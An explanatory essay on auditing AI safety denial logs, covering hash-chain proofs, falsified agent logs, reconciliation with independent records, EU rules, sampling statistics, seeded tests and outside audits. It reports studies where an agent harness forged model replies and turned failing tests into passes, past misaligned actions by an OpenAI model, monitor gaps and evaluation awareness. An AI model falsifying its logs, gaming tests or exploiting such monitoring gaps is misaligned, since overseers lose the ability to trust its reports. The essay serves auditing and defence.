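An inclusion proof shows that a particular entry is in the log. For entry 3, the operator supplies h4 and H12. The checker hashes entry 3 to get h3, combines it with h4 to get H34, combines that with H12, and compares the result with the root. Each doubling of the log adds one hash to the proof, so the proof for a log of 1,048,576 (2^20) entries contains 20 hashes, or 640 bytes at 32 bytes each. Proving that the first entry is still in a plain chain of the same length would take about a million calculations.

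A consistency proof shows that the log has only grown since the last check. Suppose the checker recorded the root, H12, when the log had two entries. The operator now supplies H34. If hashing H12 with H34 gives the new root, the first two entries are still there, unchanged and in the same order. For a log of about a million entries, a consistency proof needs at most 21 hashes.

Crosby and Wallach designed the method for an untrusted logger, which auditors must repeatedly challenge to produce these proofs. The tree gives no protection if nobody requests them. Crosby and Wallach measured more than 8,000 audits a second in 2009, so computing load is a poor reason not to ask.

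Merkle trees could be useful for denial logs because they let customers check a log without seeing anyone else's entries. A customer with a receipt for a blocked request could ask for an inclusion proof to confirm that the developer had logged the request. Anyone who kept last month's root could also check that the developer hadn't removed any old entries.

The best-known use of the method is Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for the certificates that browsers use to identify websites. Nordberg (2014) pointed out in *Auditable logs?* that it uses the trees Crosby and Wallach described. *NovaFabric* (2026), which applies the same pattern to records of AI agents, credits Certificate Transparency with deploying such logs at the scale of the internet.

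These certificate logs are also fairly complete, because of browser rules rather than the trees. Major browsers reject certificates that come without proof of logging, so a website that skips the log loses visitors. Denials have no similar check, because the user gets nothing whether or not the system logs them. But a tool could require a receipt from the log before running any action. The record of allowed actions would then be nearly complete, and a checker could count denials by subtracting the allowed actions from a separate record of attempts.

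### When a valid chain holds false entries

The program that runs an AI agent usually also writes the agent's log, so that program can write a false entry and hash it correctly. Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this in *Hearsay* with aider, a programming agent. They added a hash chain to aider's log, then made aider leave out the model's reply in 14 runs and insert a sentence the model had never written in another 14. The chain passed verification in all 28 runs.

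Records can also be incomplete without any attempt to deceive. SWE-agent, another programming agent, accepts only one tool call per reply. If the model sent several, or used an argument that SWE-agent didn't accept, SWE-agent rejected the reply and recorded neither the reply nor the rejection. Dai and colleagues found such rejections in 19 of 28 runs with one model. SWE-agent was enforcing a format, not a safety rule, but a denial log built from its records would have missed all of these rejections, and nothing in the records showed that anything was missing.

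The researchers also examined 16 agent frameworks and found none that kept a record an outsider could check without trusting the program that wrote it. Careful reading is a weak substitute for such a record. When Dai and colleagues altered one passage in each of 115 records, the best of three AI readers flagged 49% of the altered records and 5% of the originals. Panels of three people flagged 37% of the altered records and 10% of the originals.

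Zhao proves that no method of reading a log can show whether the agent left out a forbidden action. An agent that obeyed every rule in March would leave the same log as one that did the same things but also took one forbidden action without logging it. A checker who reads only the log must therefore reach the same verdict on both agents, and "the agent obeyed every rule" would be wrong for the second. Signatures and hash chains don't help, because an unrecorded action doesn't change them.

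Even if half the log is missing, one forbidden action confirmed to have gone through is enough to disprove the claim "our system rejected every forbidden action in March". Zhao recommends a third verdict, "undecidable", for cases where the records can't settle whether a claim is true, and advises auditors who use it to name the missing record.

### Separate records and earlier entries

The most direct remedy is to have a separate system write a second record. An agent's program has to contact the model and act on a computer, so Dai and colleagues recorded both kinds of traffic from outside the program and compared them with the program's own record. The agents had no other route to the network, so they couldn't avoid the second record. In a test with rules fixed in advance, this method found 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered records.

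In an earlier test, the comparison found 109 of 115 alterations but also flagged 37 of 115 unaltered records, mostly because a tool's final output never goes back to the model and so never appeared in the traffic. Adding rules to exempt harmless differences like this reduced the false alarms to one. A company should expect many false alarms when it starts comparing records, and a checker should read the company's list of exemptions, since an overly broad one could hide real gaps.

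It also matters where the second record is made. In 14 runs, Dai and colleagues made the agent's program change failing test results to passing ones before either the model or the log received them. The record of model traffic therefore contained the false results too. The record of processes on the computer revealed the change in all 11 runs where there was a failure to hide. A denial log would be similarly false if it listed an action as "rejected" when the action had run, and the best place to check for this is the tool that ran it.

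#### Recording the attempt first

A system that makes an entry only after a decision can leave out awkward cases. Kamimura (2026), in *Verifiable AI Refusal Events using SCITT*, a proposal submitted to the internet standards body IETF, would have AI services record each request before any safety check begins and then record exactly one outcome for it:

attempts = denials + outputs + errors

If a log records 1,000 attempts, 40 denials, 950 outputs and 6 errors, 4 attempts have no outcome. They may still be in progress, or somebody may have omitted their outcomes.

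The equation can't detect the deletion of attempts together with their outcomes. If the company deletes 100 attempts and their 100 harmful outputs, both sides fall by 100 and the same four attempts remain unexplained, but the denial rate rises from 4% to 4.4%. Kamimura acknowledges this weakness and proposes that companies register each entry with an outside service, which would make later deletions detectable. Registration still wouldn't reveal a request that the company never recorded.

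The proposal was at an early stage in October 2026, with no known implementations outside Kamimura's organisation. It would need a rule for fallbacks, which produce both a denial and an output, because the equation allows only one outcome per attempt. Recording the fallback as a second attempt would solve this.

Sequence numbers can also reveal missing entries, but only those lost after the numbers are assigned. *aiAuthZ* numbers each row as it enters the log, so gaps reveal deleted rows but not decisions that never reached the log. In the earlier example where Open Policy Agent dropped 40,000 of 50,000 entries, numbering the entries on arrival would give an unbroken series from 1 to 10,000. Numbering the decisions as the program made them would show how many were missing.

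#### Signed records of refused attacks

*Refusal Transparency* (Sabey, 2026), another proposal to the IETF, covers tests instead of live traffic. A vendor attacks a fresh copy of its own control system for agents and publishes a signed file with the system's full event record for each attack. Readers can check that the record contains none of the events a successful attack would have caused. Each run builds its identifiers from a number called a seed, so a vendor can't present an old record under a new seed.

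The vendor chooses the seed, though, so it could prepare a year's worth of successful runs in advance and release one a month. Having an outsider supply the seed on the day of each run would prevent this. Sabey also acknowledges that the vendor runs the attacks itself and that the file doesn't prove the tested version is the one customers use.

### Matching a log against other records

Suppose a company's agents send all their tool calls through a gateway, which gives each call a number before the permission system checks it. In one day the gateway numbers 5,000 calls. The tools' own records show 4,853 completed actions. The denial log has 120 entries and the error log has 18.

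Comparing the totals suggests a small problem. The gateway received 5,000 actions and the tools ran 4,853, a difference of 147. Of those, 138 appear in the two logs (120 + 18), so nine are unexplained. Matching the records call by call gives a different result.

| What the records show | Calls | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Gateway received it, tool ran it, no denial | 4,846 | Ordinary allowed action |
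| Gateway received it, tool didn't run it, denial logged | 115 | Confirmed denial |
| Gateway received it, tool didn't run it, error logged | 18 | Technical failure |
| Gateway received it, tool didn't run it, nothing logged | 17 | Missing denial or error entry |
| Gateway received it, tool ran it, denial logged | 4 | Rejection that the system didn't enforce |
| Tool ran it, gateway has no record | 3 | Action that bypassed the gateway |
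| Denial logged, gateway has no record | 1 | Invented, duplicated or test entry |

The totals differ by only nine, but there are 25 discrepancies, because the 17 missing entries are partly offset by the other eight (17 − 4 − 3 − 1 = 9). The totals could match even in a log with dozens of errors if those errors cancelled out.

The published deny rate would hardly change. The company would report 120 denials out of 5,000 calls, or 2.4%, while the true figure is between 2.3% (115 confirmed denials) and 2.64% (if all 17 missing entries were denials). The four actions that ran despite a logged denial and the three that bypassed the gateway matter far more for safety, but readers could not detect them from the deny rate.

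Agreement between the gateway, tool and denial logs is more trustworthy when different teams control them, because a team that can edit all three can make them match. Copies held by an outside party are stronger evidence. Dai and colleagues retrieved the model provider's copies of 708 calls and found that every one matched their second record exactly. Customers can also check their bills, but these are only a partial record because Anthropic's charges for blocked requests exclude most cybersecurity blocks.

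Even a good second record may not show who acted. In a teaching example by Zhao, an agent's signed log contains three emails, but the mail gateway delivered four from the same account. The agent may have sent the fourth without logging it, or a person may have used the account. Giving each agent its own account would settle such cases.

When the company under examination is the AI developer, its customers have the independent records. They can count the blocks they received and compare that count with the developer's. This comparison wouldn't have uncovered the hidden safeguard in Fable 5, because the customers' records would have contained only ordinary replies.

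### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act has record-keeping rules for "high-risk" systems. These are mainly AI used for purposes listed in Annex III, such as hiring and credit scoring, and AI in regulated products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices. The rules usually wouldn't cover a general chatbot's biology filter or a programming agent's permission system, so they don't apply to most of the denial logs discussed so far.

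- **Article 12** requires that high-risk systems can automatically record events throughout their lifetime. The European Commission's *Article 12* page specifies events relevant to identifying risks or major changes to the system, and to monitoring it in use.
- **Article 19** covers companies that provide high-risk systems, and sets a minimum of six months for keeping the logs.
- **Article 26** requires organisations that use the systems to keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless other law, especially data protection law, provides otherwise, according to the European Commission's *Article 26* page.

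None of these duties applies yet. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) set their starting dates at 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses and 2 August 2028 for Annex I products. Systems already in use before those dates are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The European Commission can reduce the record-keeping duties for products covered by other safety laws that are at least as protective.

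The Act does not require companies to prove that their logs are complete. Article 12 does not mention denials, and Zhao notes that it doesn't specify which records would settle a given claim. Its most detailed list of required records is for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, and that list includes the input data only for searches that found a match. Technical standards on logging were nearly complete in September 2026 and may add detail.

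Article 12 of the EU AI Act doesn't require tamper-evident logs, as *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) points out. Providers must assess whether high-risk systems comply with the Act before selling them, but for most Annex III uses they do this without an outside assessor. Compliance software may not examine the log entries either. *ComplianceAtlas* (2026) compares a company's stated retention period with the six-month minimum, a check the company could pass with half its entries missing. The tool also flags logs that record only a sample of events, though Article 12 doesn't mention sampling.

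Regulators can still demand more in particular cases. For AI systems it supervises directly, the EU's AI Office can order a company to provide access and retain data, and it can appoint independent auditors. These powers are useful after a suspected failure, but an order to retain data can't produce entries that the company has already deleted or never made.

### Privacy and deletion

Denial logs are unusually sensitive because they collect the requests that looked most suspicious, including innocent ones about illness or drugs. The EU's general data protection law, the GDPR, still applies alongside the AI Act. It limits personal data to what is necessary and requires organisations to delete it when they no longer need it. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (2025) applies both principles to log retention. But if a company deleted entry 2 from the four-entry chain at a user's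 request, a checker would find the same mismatch as if someone had tampered with the log.

*aiAuthZ* deals with this by encrypting the sensitive content of each entry and calculating the chain from a hash of that content. When the retention period ends, the system erases the encrypted content, keeps the rest of the entry and logs the erasure. The chain still passes verification, and a checker can still confirm what the system decided. The remaining entry may still be personal data if it identifies the user, so the company may eventually have to remove the link to the user too.

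Kamimura's proposal goes further by storing only a hash of each prompt. That offers little protection for short or common prompts, because anyone with access to the log could hash "What is protein?" and search for a match. Kamimura suggests restricting access and keeping entries for a limited time, but recommends keeping them for at least five years where accountability matters most. Adding a random secret to each prompt before hashing it, and later destroying the secret, would make guessing impractical without breaking the chain.

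A second record creates another copy of the data, so it should hold only what the comparison requires. In the gateway example, the tools would need to record only the call's number, the time and whether the action ran.

A log of hashes can't show whether a denial was justified, because a reviewer has to read the request to judge that. A company could keep the full text for a few months, let an outside reviewer examine a random sample, and then erase the text while keeping the hashes. After that, a checker could still count the logged denials but could no longer tell how many had stopped anything harmful.

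## How to check whether the recorded decisions were right

Suppose a reviewer reads all 145 requests that System A denied in the earlier two-system example and finds that 95 were harmful and 50 were harmless. This gives a precision of 65.5% and a list of mistakes for the developer to fix. But the reviewer can't tell how many harmful requests the system let through, because those are among the 9,855 requests it allowed, which the review didn't cover.

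detection rate = 95 ÷ (95 + harmful requests allowed)

The system's detection rate is 95% if it missed 5 harmful requests and 16% if it missed 500. The 145 denials would look the same in both cases, so a checker has to read allowed requests as well.

### Blind samples of denied and allowed requests

The checker draws one random sample from the denied requests and another from the allowed ones, mixes them, and gives them to reviewers without showing what the system decided. Reviewers who know the decision may look for reasons to agree with a denial, and may only skim a request that was allowed. The checker also hides the system's reply, because a refusal would reveal the decision. Reviewers should still see everything the system had when it decided, such as earlier messages or an agent's earlier actions.

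After labelling the requests, the reviewers can read the replies to the harmful ones that got through, to see how many gave real help.

The sample of allowed requests has to come from a complete record. For an AI agent, that means the tools' own records of completed actions, not the permission system's list of approvals. The checker should choose the entries, and only after the company has handed over a hash of the log, so that nobody can alter the chosen entries without being detected.

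### How many allowed requests to read

Suppose reviewers read 500 randomly chosen requests that System A allowed and find nothing harmful. If a share p of the allowed requests were harmful, the chance of this result would be about (1 − p)^500. That chance falls to 5% when p is about 0.6%, so the checker can be 95% confident that the true share is no higher. Statisticians call the shortcut for this calculation the rule of three:

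upper bound on the harmful share = 3 ÷ requests reviewed

For System A, 3/500 of 9,855 requests is about 59, so the system could have missed 59 harmful requests. Its detection rate would then be 95 ÷ 154, or 62%. The table shows how the bound tightens if reviewers read more requests and still find nothing harmful.

| Allowed requests reviewed | Most it could have missed | Lowest detection rate |
|---|---|---|
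| 500 | 59 | 62% |
| 1,000 | 30 | 76% |
| 2,000 | 15 | 87% |
| 5,900 | 5 | 95% |

The last row overstates the number of reviews needed. The rule of three assumes that the sample is a tiny part of the whole, but 5,900 is more than half of all the allowed requests. An exact calculation shows that about 3,900 reviews are enough to limit the misses to 5.

Even so, System A would almost never pass this test. It missed 5 harmful requests, and reviewers who read 5,900 requests would normally find about three of them. Finding even one harmful request also weakens the result of a small sample considerably. About one in five samples of 500 from System A would contain exactly one. The checker would then estimate about 20 misses, with an upper bound of more than 90 and a detection rate that could be as low as 50%.

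A sample of 500 is still worth taking because it can expose a very bad filter. System B missed 95 of its 100 harmful requests. A random sample of 500 requests it allowed would include about five harmful ones on average, with a 99% chance of at least one.

The number of reviews needed depends mainly on how rare the misses are and hardly at all on the size of the service. If a service had 10 million requests in the same proportions as System A, a clean sample of 5,900 would still support a detection rate of at least 95%. At two minutes each, those reviews would take one person nearly 200 hours, which is a lot for a small company but not for a leading AI developer. Privacy may be a bigger obstacle, since nearly all the people whose messages the reviewers read would have done nothing wrong.

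### Sampling by risk score

Many filters give each request a risk score and block those above a threshold. A checker can use such scores to focus on the allowed requests most likely to be harmful. Suppose reviewers read the 500 highest-scoring requests that System A allowed and find four of the five misses. If they had read 500 allowed requests at random, they would have had only a one in four chance of finding even one.

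But finding misses efficiently doesn't by itself show how many could remain. If reviewers also read a random 500 of the other 9,355 requests and find nothing harmful, that group could still contain up to about 56 misses by the rule of three.

To get a lower limit, the checker has to make an assumption about how well the score ranks missed requests. If the score places at least four in five of them in the top 500, finding four there suggests about five in total. The checker can test this assumption on other harmful requests known to have got past the filter. Harmful requests that the filter caught would be a poor test because they are probably easier to recognise.

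The score should preferably come from a model other than the filter. The filter's own score is good for finding requests it nearly blocked, but a request it badly misclassified may have a very low score. For example, the scores from the text filters in *0%, 45%, or 99%* would not have helped find attacks that arrived through a channel the filters couldn't read.

The checker also has to weight the results, because reviewers read a much larger share of the high-scoring requests:

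estimated misses = harmful found × group size ÷ number reviewed, added up over the groups

Each harmful request in the top 500 counts once, since reviewers read the whole group. Each one found in the random sample from the remainder would represent about 19. Readers can't account for this difference if a report gives only the combined total, such as "five harmful requests in 1,000 reviews."

### Seeded tests

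A checker can also send requests with known right answers, called seeded tests, through an ordinary customer account. These tests should pass through the same filters, settings and fallbacks as other traffic. Each harmful test needs a matched harmless one, so that a system can't do well by blocking the whole topic. The checker records what the system did and looks up each test in the denial log.

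Suppose a checker sends System A 300 tests of each kind.

| What happened | Harmful tests | Harmless tests |
|---|---|---|
| Denied, with a log entry | 279 | 29 |
| Denied, with no log entry | 6 | 1 |
| Allowed, with no denial in the log | 14 | 270 |
| Allowed, but logged as denied | 1 | 0 |

The system denied 285 harmful tests (95%) and 30 harmless ones (10%), a harm gap of 85 percentage points. The log contained 308 of the 315 denials (about 98%) and one entry for a denial that never happened. A sample drawn from the log couldn't have revealed the seven missing denials.

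The 95% detection rate has a 95% confidence interval of about 92% to 97%. Given the 95 correct denials in the real log, this implies that System A missed between three and eight harmful requests. The random sample of 500 could only show that it missed no more than 59. Seeded tests are much more efficient because every harmful test helps measure detection, while a random sample of allowed requests is almost all harmless.

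The estimate holds only if the filter catches the tests about as often as it catches real harmful requests. If attackers have found a method that the testers haven't thought of, the filter could catch 95% of the tests and none of the attacks. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the risk of losing control of AI, says it is very difficult to make test results informative beyond the settings tested. So a checker still needs some random reviews to look for kinds of misuse that the tests leave out.

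Tests built from real incidents are more realistic. Before redeploying an internal model built for long tasks, OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had previously taken misaligned actions, with a new monitoring system in place. The new system caught considerably more of these actions, and OpenAI judged all the remaining misses low in severity. This is good evidence of improvement on those failures, but the developers knew about them when they built the system, and replaying only misaligned actions can't show how often it would interrupt legitimate work.

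A system may recognise a seeded test, just as it may recognise a benchmark prompt. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, calls this evaluation awareness. Company staff could also recognise the tests if they all came from one new account. It would help to spread the tests across accounts with ordinary histories and to base them on real requests with the personal details removed. Tests of agents also need a harmless target, such as a dummy database, so that a dangerous action does no damage if the system allows it.

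### When reviewers can't agree or can't tell

The calculations so far assume that reviewers are always right. When harmful requests are rare, even a very careful reviewer's mistakes can outnumber the real misses. If reviewers wrongly call 0.5% of harmless requests harmful, they will flag about 30 harmless requests in a sample of 5,900 from System A, compared with about three real misses.

Having a second reviewer check every flagged request removes many of these errors, but it doesn't catch harmful requests that the first reviewer overlooked. If reviewers overlook one harmful request in five, finding none in a sample of 500 is consistent with up to 74 misses instead of 59. The checker can estimate both error rates by mixing in requests with known answers, and correct the results as for an automatic judge.

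Some requests have no clear answer because whether they are harmful depends on who is asking, as with the competition student's request for a program to try default passwords. Reviewers can often judge these requests better if they see the whole conversation, or an account's activity over several days, but this means reading more private material.

Reviewers need a "can't tell" option, because forcing a yes-or-no answer would hide this uncertainty. Suppose they label System A's 145 denials as 80 harmful, 40 harmless and 25 unclear. Its precision is then between 55% and 72%. Unclear cases among allowed requests matter more, because each one in a sample of 500 represents about 20 requests. Five of them would leave the checker unsure about roughly 100 requests, which is as many as all the harmful requests System A received.

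Reviewers also need to know which standard to apply. Under Fable 5's launch rules for biology, a reviewer who followed Anthropic's policy might have marked a block on a schoolchild's question as correct. Reviewers can record separately whether a decision followed the policy and whether the request was dangerous. If most false denials follow the policy, the developer needs to change the policy, and a filter that applies it more accurately won't help.

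### Appeals

Checking decisions through appeals seems to take less work than sampling, because users find the mistakes themselves. Social media companies have much more experience with appeals than AI developers do. Meta's *Report of Management on the Internal Controls Over the Calculation and Reporting* (2022) gives these figures for Facebook in the last three months of 2021. "Restored" means that Meta put the content back or removed a warning covering it.

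| Type of content | Acted on | Appealed | Restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bullying and harassment | 8.2 million | 799,400 | 363,900 |
| Hate speech | 17.4 million | 769,800 | 293,000 |
| Suicide and self-injury | 6.1 million | 200 | 95,300 |
| Spam | 1.2 billion | 21,600 | 54.1 million |

An estimate based on appeals would have put Meta's mistakes about spam at 21,600 at most. Meta restored about 2,500 times as many items, because it also reverses decisions that nobody has appealed. People appealed a far larger share of decisions about bullying, nearly one in ten. Meta warns that appeals don't indicate how accurate its decisions are, since people appeal for many reasons. It also offers no appeal for some of the most serious violations.

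The number of posts Meta restored is a better guide to false denials, but it includes only the mistakes Meta noticed. Neither figure measures false allows, because a person whose harmful post stays up has no reason to complain. Other users of a social network can at least report the post, but when a chatbot gives harmful help, usually only the person who asked for it sees the answer.

### Two outside checks of Meta's figures

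Moderation records are the closest large-scale equivalent to denial logs that outsiders have examined. Facebook (now Meta) set up the Data Transparency Advisory Group in May 2018. According to TSPA's *Report Of The Facebook Data Transparency Advisory Group*, the group was to assess the first two versions of the company's enforcement report, recommend improvements and publish its findings. Facebook's *An Independent Report on How We Measure Content Moderation* (2019) gives the central question as whether the published metrics were accurate and meaningful measures of content moderation. The group's chairs came from Yale University, and its members were paid but were not Facebook employees (Princeton SPIA, 2019).

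The group reviewed how Facebook measured its moderation. It found the methods broadly reasonable and recommended that the company publish more about the accuracy of its decisions. Its task did not include sampling posts and judging again whether each removal was right.

In 2022 the accounting firm EY examined Meta's internal controls over its enforcement report as of 31 December 2021, and the calculation of the metrics for the preceding three months. According to Meta (2022), these controls include checking that the systems that act on content, prepare the data and publish the results agree with one another, and calculating each metric at least twice by separate methods. These checks resemble matching a denial log against other records, except that Meta runs all the systems involved.

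EY concluded that Meta's statements about its controls and calculations were fair "in all material respects". It gave no assurance about Meta's policies, or about how the company identified, labelled and acted on violating content. So the audit supports the claim that Meta counted its decisions properly, but not that the decisions were correct.

Instagram's figures show how much this exclusion matters. In the same three months, Instagram acted on 5.5 million pieces of violent or graphic content and restored 2.5 million. Some of the restored content may have been removed in an earlier period, and a single faulty rule could account for much of it. EY could properly approve both numbers even if Meta had made millions of mistakes. In *Community Standards Enforcement Report Assessment Results*, Sarang accurately reported for Meta that EY had found the calculations "fairly stated", but a hurried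 reader could mistake that for approval of the moderation.

AI developers could usefully copy Meta's prevalence measure, which estimates the share of all content views that showed something violating its rules. Meta samples views from across the service and has at least two people label each item, with a third to settle disagreements. Prevalence for hate speech on Facebook was 0.02% to 0.03%.

Prevalence estimates what moderation missed, which a count of removals cannot do. It measures how often people see bad posts rather than how many exist, so one widely seen post can count for more than a thousand that nobody reads. EY checked the calculation of prevalence but not the labels behind it. If reviewers consistently overlooked a kind of hate speech, the published figure could be too low even if Meta calculated it correctly.

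### The EU's database of moderation decisions

Since September 2023, the EU's Digital Services Act has required large online platforms to send a record of each restriction they impose to a public database. Each record gives the type of restriction and the reason for it, but doesn't include the post. Because the database covers only restrictions, it resembles a denial log and contains no false allows.

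Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci (2023), in *The DSA Transparency Database*, analysed all 353 million records that eight social media platforms submitted to the database in its first 100 days. They compared the records with the companies' own moderation reports and found large contradictions. X recorded no automated decisions in the database, although its own report described software that sometimes acted on posts automatically. X also recorded acting on every item the day the item appeared, which the researchers considered very implausible without automation. The share of decisions that TikTok attributed to automation differed by about 50 percentage points between the database and its own report.

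Some errors had innocent explanations. Snapchat reported hundreds of notices from "trusted flaggers" when nobody held that official EU status, apparently because Snapchat had an internal programme with the same name. Pinterest's records were the most consistent.

Comparing a company's two accounts can prove that at least one is wrong, but agreement between them proves much less, because the company wrote both. Trujillo and colleagues had no data from outside the platforms to check the records against. The platforms also didn't publish how many posts users had made, so the researchers couldn't calculate what share of posts each platform restricted.

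A follow-up study, *When Transparency Falls Short* (Tessa, Shahi and colleagues, 2026), found little improvement in 1.58 billion records from March to October 2024, a period that included the European Parliament elections. On a single day, TikTok submitted more than 12,000 records that dated the moderation before the content's publication. These were only about 0.1% of its records that day, but a basic date check would have caught them. X still reported that 99% of its decisions were manual and that it made them without delay.

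The records were also vague. Platforms gave a catch-all reason, "scope of platform service", for about 41% of decisions, down from 43% when the database began. This made even very large changes hard to explain. Tessa and colleagues examined eight sudden peaks in moderation and could confidently link only one to the elections, because LinkedIn had labelled the comments it removed as election misinformation instead of using a general category. If an AI developer records every denial as "safety policy", outsiders will have the same difficulty explaining changes in its denials.

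The platforms said they took special measures for the elections, but the researchers found no meaningful change in the overall pattern of decisions. They did not conclude that the platforms had done nothing, since some measures would not have produced records.

*Automated Transparency* (Kaushal, Van De Kerkhof and colleagues, 2024), a broader study, used 1.58 billion records to examine who moderated what, how, why, where and when. Those records could not show whether the decisions were right, because checking that requires the posts themselves. A few thousand posts, chosen at random from those the platforms restricted and those they left up, would have been better evidence of accuracy.

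### Outside auditing of AI companies in December 2026

AI companies are only now starting to appoint regular outside auditors. On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI). The accord calls for internal controls, an internal team to check them, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and oversight by a board committee, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. It is voluntary and creates no new legal requirements.

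The companies later agreed to hire their auditors by 31 December 2026, as CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports. They are to have minimum standards for their controls in place a month later. But Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that the accord doesn't name a common auditor or a single testing method.

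The auditors' task is to assess whether the companies' controls, monitoring and detection work as intended. They could review filters and denial logs as part of this, but the accord doesn't require it. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, distinguishes between assessors who confirm that a developer did its own assessment properly and those who apply independent methods. An auditor who only confirmed the developer's figures could meet the accord's terms and, like EY, say nothing about whether the decisions were right.

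OpenAI has already appointed METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as outside assessors. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the company as saying this work supports its commitments under the accord. The first assessments focus on how models behave during training and inside OpenAI, not on customer requests.

thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* quotes OpenAI's announcement that METR will look for misaligned behaviour that existing tests and monitors may have missed in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. This could be close to a two-sided check. METR will be able to sample the model's activity as well as the monitoring records, so it can look for false allows in addition to reviewing what the monitor flagged.

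The assessors' independence is less certain. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI limits the assessors' access and, in some cases, chooses which staff they can interview. It also describes an earlier investigation in which outside researchers had six days on site and so much material that they relied heavily on AI agents to analyse it. The researchers acknowledged that the agents had significantly worse judgement than people. A random sample small enough for people to read would have given a more reliable estimate of how often something went wrong, though it would have been a poor way to reconstruct a single incident.

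No published audit appears to have sampled the customer requests that an AI developer denied and allowed, and checked whether the decisions were right. The reviews published so far have examined other things. METR reviewed Anthropic's arguments that the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 was very low, and agreed with the conclusion but found several of the supporting claims weak. It also reviewed Anthropic's arguments about the risk of AI automating research and development. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that METR and Redwood Research found gaps in the coverage of OpenAI's internal monitoring, but had not verified the company's fixes.

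Current access agreements may also prevent such an audit. In October 2026, Anthropic gave six METR employees roughly the same access as its own risk assessment teams and agreed not to veto their findings. But Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that this access excludes customer data. Without that data, METR can't read the requests that Anthropic's filters blocked or allowed. It could still send seeded tests through an ordinary account and ask Anthropic for the matching log entries, since those would contain only METR's own requests.
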